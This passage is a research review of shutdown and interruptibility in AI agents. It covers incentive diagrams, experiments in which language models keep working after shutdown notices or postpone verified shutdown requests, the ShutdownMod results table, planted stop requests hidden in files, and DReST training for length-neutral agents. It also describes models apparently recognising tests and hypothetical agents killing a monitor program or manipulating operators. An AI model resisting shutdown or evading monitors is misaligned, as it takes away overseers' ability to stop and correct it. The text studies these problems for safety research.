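Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the 2016 paper defines safe interruptibility by optimal behavior in an environment without interruptions, but doesn't explain how this affects the agent's incentives. They describe the definition fairly, since it compares the values of policies and doesn't mention what an agent would gain by disabling a button.

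Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They look for such goals in a causal influence diagram, a graph that includes the agent's decisions and rewards and has arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

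Whether the agent has an instrumental goal to disable the off switch depends on which environment the diagram describes. In the grid with interruptions, pressing the button disables the switch and keeps the agent from getting stuck. This raises its expected reward, so disabling the switch is an instrumental goal. In the same grid without interruptions, the state of the switch doesn't affect the reward, so the agent has no such goal.

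Langlois and Everitt therefore diagram the problem that each algorithm solves, which can differ from the environment that produced its data. In these diagrams, the rule that modifies actions affects the rewards of a reward maximizer but not those of Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa, so only the reward maximizer gains by adapting to it. The criticism is correct about the wording of the 2016 definition, but this later analysis provides the missing explanation of incentives for the algorithms that met it.

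Under that account, an agent could still disable its switch for an unrelated reason. Suppose a monitoring program slows down a coding agent's tests. Killing the program would raise the agent's score even in a world without interruptions, so an agent trained with Q-learning could learn to do it. Everitt and colleagues also analyze only the objective that training optimizes. A trained model may pursue a different goal, and a diagram of the training objective can't rule that out.

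### Language models that continue after a shutdown notice

Thorstad describes an experiment that Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems, running a script to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next run of the script would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

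Instructions made a large difference. When models were told to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad also cites tests in which researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models to shut down by continuing to request the next task, which eliminated the resistance. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them also eliminated it, although this should have increased resistance if they had been trying to preserve themselves. Conflicting or unclear instructions therefore probably explain much of the original result.

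*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by cutting off a record of an agent at work, inserting a shutdown request and asking a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's digital signature. The records came from 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a set of recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. With six requests, ten cut-off points and seven models, there were 63,000 tests.

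The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without naming a trusted operator or offering a signature check, at one position per task and request. In a smaller test, they hid a request to stop in files and query results that the agent read while working. The correct response was to ignore it. The table gives the percentage of genuine requests that each model didn't follow and the number of planted requests that it obeyed.

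| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
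| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

The planted requests make the high rates without a check harder to interpret. Qwen ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, but it also ignored every planted one. Ignoring a request may be reasonable when the model has no way to tell who sent it. Even with the check available, 39% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench called the request suspicious. Most of those responses came from Qwen, which rarely used the check.

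Non-compliance is better evidence of resistance when the model has already confirmed that the request is genuine. On SWE-chat, this was the case for 61% of non-compliant responses, or roughly 180 of 21,000 tests. Some of these may be harmless confusion, because in 18.5% of all non-compliant SWE-chat responses the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others, the model put the task first. For example, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

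The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average ratings on the two benchmarks were above 0.9 even before the shutdown request. On SWE-chat, the average was 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with the shutdown exchange included.

### Why these evaluations don't test the 2016 conditions

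Both studies tested finished models and didn't vary their training. To test the 2016 conditions, a researcher would need to know how often interruptions occurred in training, what they made the model do and how the trainer scored the interrupted rollouts. Developers don't appear to have published this for the models in the table. DeepSeek's report on its V4 models comes closest. It describes paused and resumed rollouts but doesn't show whether anyone overrode the model's actions.

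The results also depend heavily on the test. Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of the Terminal-Bench requests without a signature check and 0% with one. The weights were the same in both conditions, so interruptions in training alone can't explain the difference.

A high rate of non-compliance wouldn't show that a model lacked the 2016 property. A safely interruptible model rewarded for finishing tasks might ignore every written request to stop, since the 2016 scheme uses an override to stop it. A model could also comply with every request and still have learned to avoid interruption. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different interruption probabilities, including zero, and then give each copy a way to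 prevent an interruption.

### When should an agent take interruptions into account?

An agent that ignores all changes to its actions also ignores damage that it does to itself. In the whisky grid that Leike and colleagues designed, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the gold and 5 for drinking the whisky, and loses 1 for each step. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time. By a rough calculation that ignores walls, it advances one cell every ten steps on average. If the gold is five cells away, the agent needs about 50 steps instead of 5, and loses far more points than it gained from the whisky.

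A Q-learning agent drinks the whisky anyway, because it values the state after drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold. Langlois and Everitt showed the trade-off in experiments with a smaller version of the grid and random moves biased away from the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
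| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The earlier remedy of treating the drunkenness as part of the environment means recording the moves the drunk agent intended. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the change to those moves depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it can't represent a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

Language-model trainers also have to decide which interruptions an agent should learn from. If an agent crashes its sandbox by filling the memory, finishing the rollout in a fresh copy with more memory would remove the low score that could teach it to use less. The trainer should make this correction only for interruptions that the agent isn't supposed to learn from.

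An operator's interruption can also carry information about the task. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. In practice, an operator may stop an agent because the reward overlooks some harm. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down should make an agent more confident that continuing would be dangerous. An agent that learns as though the interruption never happened misses this warning and keeps pursuing the faulty reward whenever nobody stops it.

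Scheduled interruptions are another exception. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that is offline for an hour every night at 2 a.m. They want it to accept the interruption but also prepare for it, to minimize the harm, and they say this may require a completely different solution. Suppose that at 1 a.m. an agent could start a two-hour database migration that fails if interrupted. An agent that acts as though no interruption will occur starts the migration. A reward maximizer would wait until 3 a.m., but it would also cancel the nightly interruption if it could.

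Telling the agent how much time is left, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for time limits that are part of the task, would help it prepare but wouldn't stop it from moving the deadline. Preparation can also conflict with obedience when the notice is short. In one ShutdownMod request, the operator warned the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget and told it to stop immediately. Kimi K3 instead tried to apply its fix before the budget ran out. That might have been right before a scheduled interruption, but here it disobeyed the operator's instruction.

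### Rewarding indifference to trajectory length

A different approach is to change the reward so that the agent has no preference about how long it runs. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, call this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Under POST, an agent may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another but has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one. They argue that such an agent plausibly wouldn't spend resources to make one length more likely than another, and so wouldn't spend them on resisting shutdown.

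The DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) reward function reduces the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length. As a simplified example, suppose each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9, and the agent does as well as possible for whichever length it picks. Four long trajectories earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while two long and two short ones earn 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. Training therefore favors choosing lengths at random.

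Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, measure the result with two scores. If L is the length of a trajectory and C the number of coins that the agent collects in a grid, the scores are

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l P(L=l)\log_2 P(L=l), \qquad \text{Usefulness} = \sum_l P(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid L=l]}{C^*_l}$$

where C*_l is the highest expected number of coins for length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time.

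According to Thorstad, agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both scores in grid environments. Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models with DReST and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that these models chose to pay in 5 to 20 percentage points fewer of their answers than models fine-tuned with a conventional reward. When influencing shutdown brought little expected gain, the difference was 17 to 27 points. This is more direct evidence about shutdown than the truncation experiments, because the models could influence when it happened. But the models were trained for a different aim, and the comparison doesn't vary interruptions during training.

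POST also covers fewer kinds of interruption than the 2016 scheme. If a monitor forces a rollback and then lets the agent continue, the trajectory may be as long as it would have been without the rollback. POST allows preferences between trajectories of the same length, so the agent could still prefer to avoid the rollback.

Thorstad's main objection is that indifference to length makes agents less capable. In his example, an agent moves through a grid containing two coins. It has two steps, but pressing a button gives it three more, which lets it collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. Both can get the maximum usefulness score, because that score compares each trajectory only with others of the same length. Thorstad adds that the number of coins lost can grow without limit as the longer trajectory offers more. With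 two equally likely lengths, however, the neutral agent never loses more than half of what it could have collected.

How much this matters for a language model depends on what counts as length. In the earlier example, a 50-step method succeeded 30% of the time and a 200-step method 90%. If length means the number of steps in a task, a neutral agent would choose each method half the time and succeed in 60% of attempts instead of 90%. If it means the time until an operator shuts the system down, finishing an ordinary task may not require choosing between lengths, and the success rate could fall much less.

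According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection by noting that the expected number of coins captures the ordinary meaning of usefulness better than their usefulness score does. Thorstad doubts that the tradeoff is worthwhile until there is stronger evidence that agents would resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic. He argues that Thornley's earlier shutdown theorem applies to agents that nobody has asked to stop, and that a clear request would change what many agents prefer to do.

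The ShutdownMod results are relevant to this argument, though two of the paper's authors, Thornley and Ziakas, also work on DReST. Some models continued even after verifying a request, so a genuine request isn't always enough to stop a model. But most models nearly always complied when they could check the signature, and the tests involved ordinary software tasks, not catastrophes.
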